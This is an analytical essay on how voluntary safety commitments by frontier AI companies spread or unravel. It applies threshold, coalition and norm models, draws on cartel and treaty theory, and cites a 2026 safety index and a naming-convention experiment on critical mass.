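# Tipping Points in Voluntary Safety Commitments Among Frontier AI Developers

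## Voluntary commitments, expected practices and tipping points

In artificial intelligence (AI), a voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. Much of what AI companies do for safety has rested on such promises since 2023. The most important ones come from frontier developers, the roughly ten companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available. How many of them must commit to a safety practice before customers, courts and rivals expect it of every developer, and what leads developers to abandon their commitments?

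By mid-2026, companies had reportedly weakened one voluntary safety commitment, while another voluntary practice had become a legal requirement. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided a pause commitment. A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a stated level. Companies also began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which are their policies for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish one. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027.

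The same four companies had promised both to publish and to pause, so the number of signatories cannot explain why only the promises to publish held. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* presented the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That seems right about pausing but too gloomy about publishing, because the state laws mainly took over disclosure, which is easier to promise than a pause.

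### The companies

The Index covers nine companies. Its reviewers graded them on the American A-to-F scale, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Base and best-known product | Published safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States; Claude | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States; ChatGPT | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory; Gemini | Yes | C |
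| Meta | United States; owner of Facebook | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | China; GLM models | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China; Qwen models | No | D- |
| xAI | United States; Grok | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | China; DeepSeek models | No | F |
| Mistral | France; models that anyone can download | No full framework | F |

The grades deserve some caution. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose customers adapt the models and add their own safety controls. The table omits Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42, though all three have published frameworks.

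One household's decision hardly affects how widely a practice is adopted in a town of ten thousand households, but among nine companies each decision moves the total by eleven percentage points, and everyone knows who made it. A count such as "five of nine" means little without knowing which five, because the companies carry unequal weight. If a developer with one of the strongest models stays out of an agreement, the others risk losing customers and their technical lead to it. A company well behind the frontier poses much less of a threat. A company's weight can also change. DeepSeek kept its place in the Index although it had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection in April 2026.

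### Signing, publishing, following and paying

People often use the word "commitment" for four separate things: a promise a company signs, usually alongside others and often with a government as host; a policy the company publishes on its own; a safety practice, meaning something the company actually does to reduce risk; and a penalty it suffers when it fails to follow that practice.

A company can sign a commitment, publish a policy or adopt a practice without doing the other two. xAI has a published framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breached capability threshold to a decision about release. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a company has said it will take stronger measures. Z.ai has no published framework, but the reviewers still credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents.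 Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Outsiders can see signatures and documents far more easily than conduct, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful.

Penalties are the hardest part to find. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford observed in February 2025 that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time with few immediate consequences. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which announced after staff protested against a military project in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google formally dropped that promise in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation.

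Wildeford also described how skipping a precaution could expose a company to liability without any new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Once a precaution is common in an industry, even if not universal, a company that skipped it is harder to defend. Each company that adopts the precaution would then raise the legal risk for those that haven't. Wildeford cited no verdict against an AI company on this ground, so for now this is an argument about how judges would reason.

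From here on, "expected practice" means a safety practice that most firms follow and that customers, staff, the press, courts or governments penalize firms for omitting. A practice that firms can drop without penalty does not qualify, even if most of them follow it.

### What firms expect of one another

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) explained why people follow a rule by distinguishing two beliefs and a preference, all of which a social norm requires. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough of the relevant group conforms. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of the group thinks one ought to conform, and may punish those who do not. Thekind of preference required is conditional, meaning that a person prefers to conform only while holding both expectations.

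A convention can last without the normative belief because anyone who breaks it mainly hurts themselves. A common template for AI companies to report test results would be close to a convention. Delaying a profitable launch until the tests are finished is different because a company can gain by free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost.

Bicchieri used a two-player game to show how a norm affects that temptation. The table applies the game to two firms and a costly safety practice, and gives each firm's ranking of the outcomes.

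| What the two firms do | Ranking without a norm | Ranking with a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the practice | Second best for each | Best for each |
| One keeps it, one drops it | Worst for the keeper, best for the dropper | Worst for the keeper, third for the dropper |
| Both drop it | Third for each | Second best for each |

Without a norm, a firm does better by dropping the practice whatever its rival does, and learning that the rival is trustworthy makes dropping it more tempting. With a norm, sanctions make dropping the practice alone only a firm's third-best outcome, so a firm that expects its rival to keep the practice does best to keep it too. But both firms dropping the practice is also a stable outcome. If each expects the other to drop it, both will, and neither can do better by keeping it alone.

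People have different thresholds for how many others must follow a practice before they will follow it too. Bicchieri stressed that the decision depends on whether a person believes their threshold has been reached. A firm's threshold is likewise the number of other firms that must adopt a practice before it will. Since rivals cannot observe one another's internal testing, they judge adoption from published policies and news of backsliding, both of which can mislead.

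The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a 2009 experiment in which Bicchieri and Xiao asked people to divide money with a passive partner. They told some participants what earlier players had done, some what earlier players thought one ought to do, and some both. Either kind of information changed behaviour on its own, but when one pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about what others had done made a difference. Dividing money in a laboratory differs greatly from running an AI company, and executives answer to boards and investors as well as to their peers. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that new declarations can sustain a practice that firms can see their rivals abandoning.

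Bicchieri reserved the term "moral norm" for rules that people follow whatever others do. A company's promise can likewise be unconditional or conditional. A conditional commitment holds only while specified others do the same, and the calls for a pause that AI companies made in 2026 were all of this type.

### Tipping points and common shocks

A tipping point is the number of adopters above which the remaining firms gain by adopting and below which adopters gain by stopping. If the tipping point among nine firms is five, then the other three firms have reason to join when there are six adopters, but when there are only four, those four have reason to leave.

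Three related terms are easily confused with "tipping point". A committed minority is a group of actors who keep to a practice whatever the others do. Critical mass is the smallest committed minority that gets the rest of the group to adopt the practice. A minimum viable coalition is the smallest number of firms that are better off all adopting than if no firm adopted, even when the others stay out. Such a coalition may last for years without attracting another member.

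Unravelling is a series of withdrawals or weakenings, each of which makes the next more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. The residents gradually stop expecting honesty from one another, and then see no reason to be honest themselves.

Similar decisions by several developers do not by themselves prove that a tipping point has occurred. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Each reversal may have made the next one easier, or all four companies may have been responding to the same demand from defence ministries and the same change in world politics. Google cited both competition and geopolitics, which is consistent with either explanation.

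The economist Charles Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, called this the reflection problem. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone which causes the other, or whether both respond to something else. Manski distinguished endogenous effects, where a member's behaviour depends on how common that behaviour is in the group, from correlated effects, where members act alike because they are similar or face the same surroundings. Only endogenous effects can produce a tipping point. A new law or a public scandal that pushes every firm at once is a common shock, which produces correlated effects.

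The difficulty is mathematical, and more data of the same sort will not remove it. A simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows why. Let *m* be the rise in the share of firms that follow a practice, *s* the direct push from outside, and *β* the strength with which each firm responds to the group's average. Then

*m* = *βm* + *s*, which gives *m* = *s* / (1 − *β*).

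If adoption rises by 20 percentage points after a law passes, the law may have directly caused all 20 while the firms ignored one another (*s* = 20, *β* = 0). Or it may have directly caused 10, with imitation doubling the effect (*s* = 10, *β* = 0.5). An observer who has only the adoption figures can't tell which happened.

The formula also shows that imitation alone is not enough for tipping. For any *β* between 0 and 1 it has a single solution, so the group magnifies the push but returns to its earlier state when the push ends. A tipping point requires two self-sustaining outcomes, as in Bicchieri's game with a norm.

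Safety frameworks raise this problem. Wildeford took the burst of new frameworks in February 2025 as a sign that the industry was serious about its promises. But it coincided with an international AI summit in Paris, which gave every company the same date to aim for. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

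### Tests for the cases that follow

It is hard to tell whether later adopters responded to earlier ones. Manski listed three sources of evidence on such effects: controlled experiments, people's own statements about their reasons, and records of behaviour. Experiments are not feasible here because nobody can assign AI companies to groups at random. Companies' public statements may be unreliable because a company that wants to abandon a promise has a strong incentive to blame its competitors. Better evidence would be adoption by a company that was not subject to the law or deadline the others shared, or an internal document from the time that gives a rival's decision as the reason.

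A postponed release shows that a company has changed its behaviour, as does a test it would not otherwise have run. Signing a commitment or adopting a new policy is not enough to show this.

Lost contracts, departing staff, lawsuits and fines all count as consequences for a developer that omits a practice. A bad grade counts only if somebody acts on it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he is not a neutral source.

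The evidence from bans on military use is mixed. Companies that had refused defence work began to seek it. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, so keeping a limit was expensive in that case. It remains unclear whether the companies were following one another.

### The AI commitments by date

- July 2023: Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, make safety commitments at the White House.
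- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 release frameworks around the Paris summit.
- July 2025: The European Union publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may choose to sign.
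- January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect.
- By June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pause commitments.
- By July 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on conditions.
- October and November 2026: Anthropic and then OpenAI announce arrangements for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee.

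## How many firms are enough: models of joining and leaving

Two groups of firms with almost the same attitudes can end up with very different numbers of adopters. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* with an imaginary crowd of 100 potential rioters. One person will riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window and nobody joins.

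Suppose six firms are deciding whether to adopt a safety practice, and each has a threshold, the number of other firms that must adopt before it will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first firm adopts without waiting for anyone, the second follows, and so on until all six have adopted. If the second firm's threshold rises from 1 to 2, adoption stops at one firm, even though the second and third firms would each adopt if the other did.

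Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Observers could just as easily misjudge five firms that have not adopted a practice, since all of them may be willing to adopt it if enough other firms did. Average attitudes are not much better as a guide to what a group will do. When Granovetter gave the crowd normally distributed thresholds and held the average at 25, the final number of rioters rose gradually with the standard deviation, reaching about six at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. Just above that value, the number jumped to nearly 100.

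One firm's exit can also lead others to leave, which Granovetter called a reverse bandwagon. Suppose all six firms with thresholds from 0 to 5 have adopted. If the firm with threshold 5 leaves, the others still have enough fellow adopters to stay. If the firm with threshold 2 leaves instead, the firms with thresholds 5, 4 and 3 then leave in that order, and two adopters remain. So an early adopter's exit causes more firms to leave than a late adopter's, at least if firms need as many fellow adopters to stay as they did to join.

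### The minimum viable coalition

Thresholds predict what firms will do but not whether they will be better off. Judging that requires a model of their payoffs, which *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) provides for yes-or-no choices like joining a commitment. Schelling quotes a hockey player who told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

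Suppose there are six firms, and each one that adopts a safety practice gives every firm, itself included, a benefit of 1. The benefit might be a lower chance of an accident that turns the public against the industry. Adopting costs the firm *c*. If *k* firms adopt, each adopter gets *k* − *c* and each of the others gets *k*.

If *c* is 2.4, two adopters would each get 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, less than the zero they would get if nobody adopted. Three would each get 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so the minimum viable coalition is three.

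Even after three firms adopt, the others have no incentive to join and the three have no incentive to stay. If *j* other firms adopt, a firm gets *j* + 1 − 2.4 by adopting and *j* by free riding. For example, if all six adopt, each gets 3.6, but a firm that then drops out gets 5. There is no tipping point because adopting leaves a firm 1.4 worse off however many others adopt.

Schelling wrote that members of such a coalition resent the free riders but still profit from membership. He also noted that the number of outsiders matters more for some problems than for others. Shipowners who pay for a lighthouse need only enough members to share the cost, however many other ships use the light. Whalers who limit their catch may gain nothing if enough other boats hunt without limit. A shared system for reporting AI incidents is probably closer to the lighthouse, so three committed firms could make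 it worthwhile. An agreement to delay dangerous models is probably closer to the whaling limit, and a single capable firm outside the agreement might defeat it.

### When staying out becomes costly

Now suppose each non-adopter loses 0.5 for every firm that has adopted, perhaps because customers ask why it lacks a precaution its rivals take, or because a court compares it with those rivals. The table shows a firm's payoffs when *c* is 2.4.

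| Other firms that have adopted | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5 | 2.5 |

With the penalty, a firm does better to adopt once three others have. In general it adopts if

*j* + 1 − *c* > *j* − 0.5*j*, which simplifies to *j* > 2(*c* − 1).

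For *c* = 2.4 the right-hand side is 2.8, so a firm gains by adopting the practice if at least three others have adopted it. The tipping point is three adopters. With exactly three, each outsider gains by joining because there are three other adopters, while each member gains by leaving because there are only two. The practice spreads if an outsider moves first and collapses if a member does. With four adopters, every firm prefers to adopt.

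Small changes in cost have large effects.

| Cost of the practice | Minimum viable coalition | Other adopters a firm must see | Payoff if all six adopt | Payoff for one firm that stays out while five adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 3.4 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 4.0 | 5 | None is enough | 2.0 | 2.5 |

At a cost of 3.4, the right-hand side is 4.8, so a firm adopts only if all five others do. Universal adoption can last, but only narrowly, because each firm gets 2.6 by staying and 2.5 by leaving. If one firm leaves for any reason, each remaining firm has only four other adopters and gets 1.6 by staying and 2.0 by leaving. Each further exit makes staying less attractive, until no adopters remain. The first firm to leave would gain by returning, but only if it did so before any others left.

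At a cost of 4, a firm would adopt the practice only if more than six others did, and there are only five others. No number of adopters can therefore tip the group, even though all six firms would be better off if everyone adopted (2.0 each) than if no one did (zero). A practice may fail to spread even when every firm would prefer that everyone follow it.

The tipping point exists because the gain from adopting rises with the number of adopters. The economists Heal and Kunreuther (2010) proved a general version of this result for games of this kind, assuming that universal refusal and universal adoption were both stable. The number of other adopters a firm needs to see equals the loss it would suffer by adopting alone, divided by the amount that each further adopter adds to its gain. In the six-firm example at a cost of 2.4, that is 1.4 divided by 0.5, or 2.8 again. A penalty that does not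 depend on the number of adopters, such as a well-enforced law, can work without a tipping point. With a flat fine of 1.5 for every non-adopter, each firm would be better off by 0.1 if it adopted, even if no other firm did.

The payoffs also explain why firms' thresholds differ. If the six firms have costs of 0.9, 1.4, 1.9, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.4 and the penalty is unchanged, their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Raising the second firm's cost from 1.4 to 1.6 lifts its threshold to 2, and adoption stops at one firm. But if its cost rises after all six have adopted, nobody leaves, because the five other adopters exceed that firm's new threshold. The same set of costs can therefore leave the group at one adopter or at six, depending on its history. If all six firms have a cost of 2.4, they all have a threshold of 3, and nobody adopts without a committed minority of three.

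These figures are not estimates for real AI companies, but they suggest why the same signatories might publish safety frameworks and yet not keep a pause commitment. If publishing cost 1.4 and pausing cost 4, with the same benefits and penalties, a firm would publish once it saw one other firm do so but would never pause.

### Which firms can tip the rest

Schelling's basic model counts every participant equally, but it can include an actor that counts as two. Frontier developers differ by much more than that in their customers, influence on regulators and the strength of their models.

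Suppose that in the six-firm example one leader's adoption lowers each outsider's payoff by 1.5 instead of 0.5, because customers treat the leader's practice as the standard. If adopting costs 2.4, the leader alone can now bring in the other five, since 1.5 exceeds the 1.4 that each would otherwise lose by adopting. If adopting costs 3.4, the leader and two ordinary firms are enough, where it previously took five. The leader also gains a veto, because five ordinary firms cannot keep the practice going without it. Its own incentive to stay is no stronger than before. When everyone else has adopted, it still gets 2.6 inside and 2.5 outside, and it would do better to leave if one other firm left.

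Heal and Kunreuther showed that the smallest group able to tip everyone consists of the members whose adoption most raises the others' gain from adopting, provided that each member's influence falls equally on all the others and does not depend on who else has adopted. In an earlier paper, *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), they found that the smallest such group is also the cheapest to bring over. A government or foundation with limited influence would then do best to start with the most influential firms rather than the most willing.

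The most influential firm may have the least reason to adopt a new practice. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, ten agents choose between the status quo and a new practice. The new practice gives each agent a payoff equal to the number of others who have chosen it. The status quo gives 0.91 to the first agent, 1.82 to the second, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. If the tenth agent switches, the first follows because 1 is more than 0.91, the second follows because 2 is more than 1.82, and so on until all ten have switched. No other agent can start a complete cascade. The result is not quite stable, although Heal and Kunreuther treated it as stable, because the tenth agent gets 9 from the new practice and could get 9.1 from the status quo. If it switches back, the ninth agent follows, then the eighth, and so on until all ten have returned to the status quo. Someone would have to pay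 the tenth agent a little more than 0.1 to keep it from switching back.

Falling costs can have the same effect as rising penalties. If each adopter made the practice 0.5 cheaper for the next, the firms' choices would shift exactly as they do with the penalty. Heal and Kunreuther (2011) applied their model to climate policy in *Tipping Climate Negotiations* and gave unleaded petrol as an example of falling costs. The United States moved first, found a replacement for lead and worked out how to modify car engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to build the new engines anyway to sell in America, so the main task left for countries that followed was adapting their refineries. Italian petrol stations had stocked unleaded fuel for German tourists for several years before Italy formally adopted it, though Heal and Kunreuther acknowledged that nobody had formally studied the Italian case.

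For treaties, they set out three conditions for a group of members to tip the rest:

- joining becomes cheaper as membership grows;
- staying out has a cost that at least does not fall as membership grows;
- once enough have joined, staying out costs more than joining.

They thought tariffs on goods from non-members could impose that cost. They also observed that the European Union had cut emissions and recruited others, but the rest of the world had not followed, so the EU could not be a tipping group by itself. A large, committed bloc can fail to tip others if it doesn't lower the cost of joining or raise the cost of refusing enough.

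### Conduct that others cannot see

The models so far assume that every firm knows what the others do. Schelling called this an especially easy case, because people can hide some choices, such as whether they carry a loaded gun, and cannot prove other choices even if they want to. He suggested that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons.

Secrecy weakens the penalty for staying out. Suppose outsiders have a probability *d* of detecting a firm that has not adopted, and an undetected firm escapes the penalty. When all five other firms have adopted, the expected penalty is 2.5*d*. At a cost of 2.4, this must exceed 1.4, so *d* must be above 56 per cent. Otherwise, a firm can gain by quietly dropping the practice while claiming to follow it. At a cost of 3.4, *d* must be above 96 per cent. Costly practices need nearly perfect checking because a firm has little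 to lose by cheating, even when all the others comply.

Firms can also hide good conduct. Granovetter described villagers who adopt family planning but keep it private because they fear being among the few. Enough villagers may already have adopted it to persuade the rest, but nobody knows. Similarly, when an AI company runs a careful test and keeps the result confidential, its rivals can't count it among the firms that follow the practice. Publishing more can help a practice spread in that situation, but it can also do harm if it reveals that fewer firms comply than everyone had assumed.

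### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to be small or shallow

Companies could try to escape free riding by agreeing to adopt safety commitments together. If no court or government will enforce the agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving.

Economists first modeled joining and leaving for cartels, in which firms limit production to raise prices. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) called a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Outsiders always earn more than members because they get the higher price without limiting production. A member may still stay because leaving would lower the price for every firm, including itself.

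In their worked example, the only stable cartel has three firms whenever the industry has at least four. In an industry of six, their formulas give each firm a profit of 0.125 with no cartel. With a cartel of three, each member earns 0.133 and each outsider 0.142. A member that left would earn 0.132 and an outsider that joined would earn 0.141, so either would lose slightly by switching. If all six joined, each would earn 0.167, but that agreement would not be stable. With a hundred firms, the stable cartel still has only three members and would barely affect the price.

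The six-firm safety example without a penalty shows the same logic more simply. Suppose the members make a conditional commitment to stop if the practice is no longer worthwhile for those who remain. A member then has a reason to stay only if its exit would end the agreement. At a cost of 2.4, a coalition of three holds because if one member left, the other two would be losing money and would stop as well, so the leaver would get zero instead of 0.6. A coalition of four does not hold because if one member left, the remaining three would still gain by continuing, and the leaver would get 3 instead of 1.6.

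| Cost of the practice | Size of the self-enforcing agreement | Each member's gain | Each firm's gain if all six could be held to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agreement includes everyone only when even universal cooperation achieves little. When there is much to gain, most firms stay outside.

The economist Scott Barrett (1994) reached similar conclusions about environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. He used one model in which countries decide once whether to join and another in which they interact indefinitely. In both, agreements could do little to help when many countries shared the resource. The second result matters because people often expect repeated interaction to make up for the lack of enforcement.

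The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) worked through one of Barrett's models with ten identical countries that share a resource damaged by pollution. Treaty members choose cuts that maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Without a treaty, each country cuts pollution by 40 units and gets a payoff of 3,800. The stable treaty has three members, which cut 120 units each and get 4,600, while each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth country would get 5,600 if it joined, less than the 6,200 it gets outside. Full cooperation would raise the total payoff from 38,000 to 200,000, but the three-member treaty raises it only to 57,200, achieving about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

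Members of that treaty respond to an exit by cutting less, but only as far as this serves their own interests. When there are many members, one departure hardly changes what is best for the rest, so the punishment is mild. The FAO found that in another version of the model the number of signatories could be anything from none to all, depending on costs and benefits, but large groups signed only when cooperation gained them little.

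Nine companies are not necessarily few enough to avoid this trap. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that how many is too many depends on the problem. For some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 can sustain it.

Unlike countries, companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce. But as the FAO noted, many countries outlaw cartel agreements between firms. A contract among competitors to delay a product might violate these laws, even if its purpose was safety.

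### Races with pledges

These models treat firms' positions as fixed, whereas AI developers are also racing to finish first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) models pledges in such a race. Two developers compete for a large prize, and each can either take precautions or skip them to move faster. The winner takes the prize, or the two split it if they tie, but a developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The model is evolutionary, so developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

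For a simplified calculation, suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the disaster has probability *p*, and the prize is so large that the cost of precautions hardly matters. Let the prize be 1, and measure earnings over the time a careful developer needs to finish.

| Developer and rival | Developer's expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Careful against careful | 0.5 |
| Careful against fast | 0 |
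| Fast against careful | 1.5(1 − *p*) |
| Fast against fast | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

Two careful developers do better than two fast ones if 0.5 exceeds 0.75(1 − *p*), which requires a risk *p* above 33 per cent. But careful conduct spreads by copying only if it earns more than fast conduct when both are equally common. This requires 0.5 + 0 to exceed 1.5(1 − *p*) + 0.75(1 − *p*), which happens when the risk is above 78 per cent. Between those two figures, both developers would be better off careful, but fast conduct spreads.

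Penalising every developer that skips precautions could correct this, but it would also slow races where the risk is low and speed is beneficial. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to pledge safe conduct, with rivals or a government punishing only those who break the pledge. Developers facing low risk could decline to pledge and go fast. In the short races they modelled, this arrangement produced the socially better result across the range of risks.

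The pledges worked because breaking them carried a penalty. At a risk of 50 per cent, a developer that breaks its pledge while its rival keeps it can expect a payoff of 0.75 instead of 0.5. A penalty of less than 0.25 would not stop it, and a pledge with no penalty leaves the race unchanged. Most promises AI companies have made since 2023 are closer to pledges with no penalty. A pledge also gives no protection against a developer that never signs. In that race, the careful signer gets nothing, and the rival faces no penalty because it has broken no promise.

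The model's measure of a good outcome also calls for caution because it includes only the developers' benefits. In a disaster, the careless developer loses only its own winnings. If an accident also harmed the public, precautions would be worth taking at risks well below 33 per cent, and leaving low-risk developers to decide for themselves would look less attractive.

### What the models leave out

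Commercial competition may instead make adopting less attractive as more firms join. Heal and Kunreuther argued that a climate treaty becomes less of a commercial handicap as more competitors join it. But Schelling pointed out that the more other whalers hold back, the more whales are left for the one who does not. The six-firm example can include this effect if each adopter gives every outsider some extra business. At a cost of 2.4, extra business worth 0.22 per adopter is enough to remove the tipping point. The net penalty for staying out then grows by only 0.28 per adopter and reaches 1.4 when all five others have joined, which equals the loss from adopting. Above 0.22, staying out is better even for the last firm.

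This is probably the most important omission for frontier AI. A company gains few customers by not publishing its safety policy when rivals publish theirs, but it could win much of the market by continuing to release models while rivals delay theirs. Publishing could therefore have a tipping point while pausing has none, even if customers and governments disapproved equally of companies that did not publish and companies that did not pause.

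Firms may also look further ahead than the models allow. At a cost of 3.4 with the penalty, a firm that expects the others to stay would get 2.6 by staying and 2.5 by leaving. If it expects its exit to end the whole practice, it would get zero by leaving. Fear of collapse can therefore sustain an agreement that looks fragile in the models. Looking ahead can also destroy an agreement, because a firm that thinks a rival is about to leave has reason to leave first.

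Real choices rarely have only two options. Schelling showed that a third option can carry a group to an outcome it would not otherwise reach. In one of his examples, few people will take the best option until many others have moved, but an intermediate option is attractive from the start. People move to the intermediate option, their numbers make the best one worthwhile, and eventually nobody uses the intermediate one. A modest testing practice might lead companies to a stricter one in the same way, but only if it made the stricter practice more rewarding or less burdensome. That is not guaranteed, and companies might stop at the modest version.

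Whether a practice is voluntary or required can also change its value to those who follow it. Schelling noted that a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look timid, while nobody thought less of a baseball player for wearing the batting helmet that the league required. Similarly, investors may think a company that voluntarily delays a model has fallen behind, but they would not draw that conclusion from a delay required of everyone. Replacing a promise with a law could therefore make the same delay less harmful to a company's reputation with investors, even if the law imposed no fine.

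Finally, nobody can observe a company's threshold before it acts. Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt, then relating them to people's characteristics to predict adoption in other groups. He reported that David Dozier tried this with records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted adoption in the other five. The method beat ordinary statistical predictions only when the women's characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and some of those characteristics could not have been measured in advance. For frontier developers, there are about nine cases rather than 23 villages, and shared summits and legal deadlines make the order in which they acted less clear.

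## Laboratory experiments on tipping

Laboratory experiments avoid some of the problems that make AI companies hard to study. Researchers can put many similar groups through the same situation, set the payoffs and vary only the size of the committed minority. The best-known result is that a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a group's convention, and campaigners have used that figure as a rule for social change in general. The essay *Social tipping points are probably overrated* disputes this use and quotes the environmental journalist George Monbiot, who wrote that evidence suggests "the threshold is roughly 25% of the population".

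In an industry with six or seven leading developers, 25 per cent would mean two companies. Whether two would be enough to tip the industry depends on what the experiment's participants were doing when their groups tipped.

### Choosing a name for a face

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software randomly paired the members of a group and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each typed a name for the person. Both partners gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to a new partner. They never knew who their partners were. Nobody earned anything extra if the whole group agreed.

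Every group soon settled on one name anyway. The researchers treated a convention as established once no more than two players were departing from it. The confederates they had planted in the group then all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended. According to Centola and colleagues' supplement, the rival names had often become conventions in earlier experiments, so the new name was about as good as the old one.

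The ten groups formed five pairs. One group in each pair had a committed minority smaller than 25 per cent, and the other had one of 25 to 31 per cent. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the final round an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players in their groups were using the new name. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent brought over between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players, and the minority of 31 per cent brought over all of them. In one pair, the group that tipped had just one more confederate than the group that did not.

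The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. The experiment therefore places the critical mass between those figures for this game and these players, and the more exact number comes from a model.

### Why the figure was close to 25 per cent

In the model, each person remembers the last *M* names they heard from others and uses the most common one. Centola and colleagues found that the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of their participants' choices when *M* was about 12. When they simulated 1,000 people with that memory length, the critical mass was 24.2 per cent.

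A short calculation gives the same figure. Let *C* be the committed share of the group and *x* the share of everyone, committed or not, who is using the new name. Let *g*(*x*) be the chance that the new name is the more common one among a person's last 12 observations, with a coin toss to settle a tie. The group stops changing when

*x* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*g*(*x*).

The new name spreads to the whole group once *C* passes 24.2 per cent. If *C* is 20 per cent, the new name stalls at about 21 per cent of the group. One or two ordinary players in a hundred switch because they happen to have met enough confederates, but they soon meet people using the old name and switch back. If *C* is 25 per cent, players who switch by chance persuade others faster than they switch back, and the equation's only solution is everyone using the new name.

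Tipping in this game therefore starts with players who happen to meet a disproportionate number of confederates. When confederates make up a quarter of the group and everyone else still uses the old name, a player has about a 5 per cent chance of having met confederates in at least six of the last 12 rounds, which is enough to make that player switch.

The length of people's memory matters for the same reason. If people remember only their last four observations, a short run of confederates can mislead them, and a minority of just over 10 per cent is enough to tip the group. If they remember 100, the critical mass rises to about 40 per cent.

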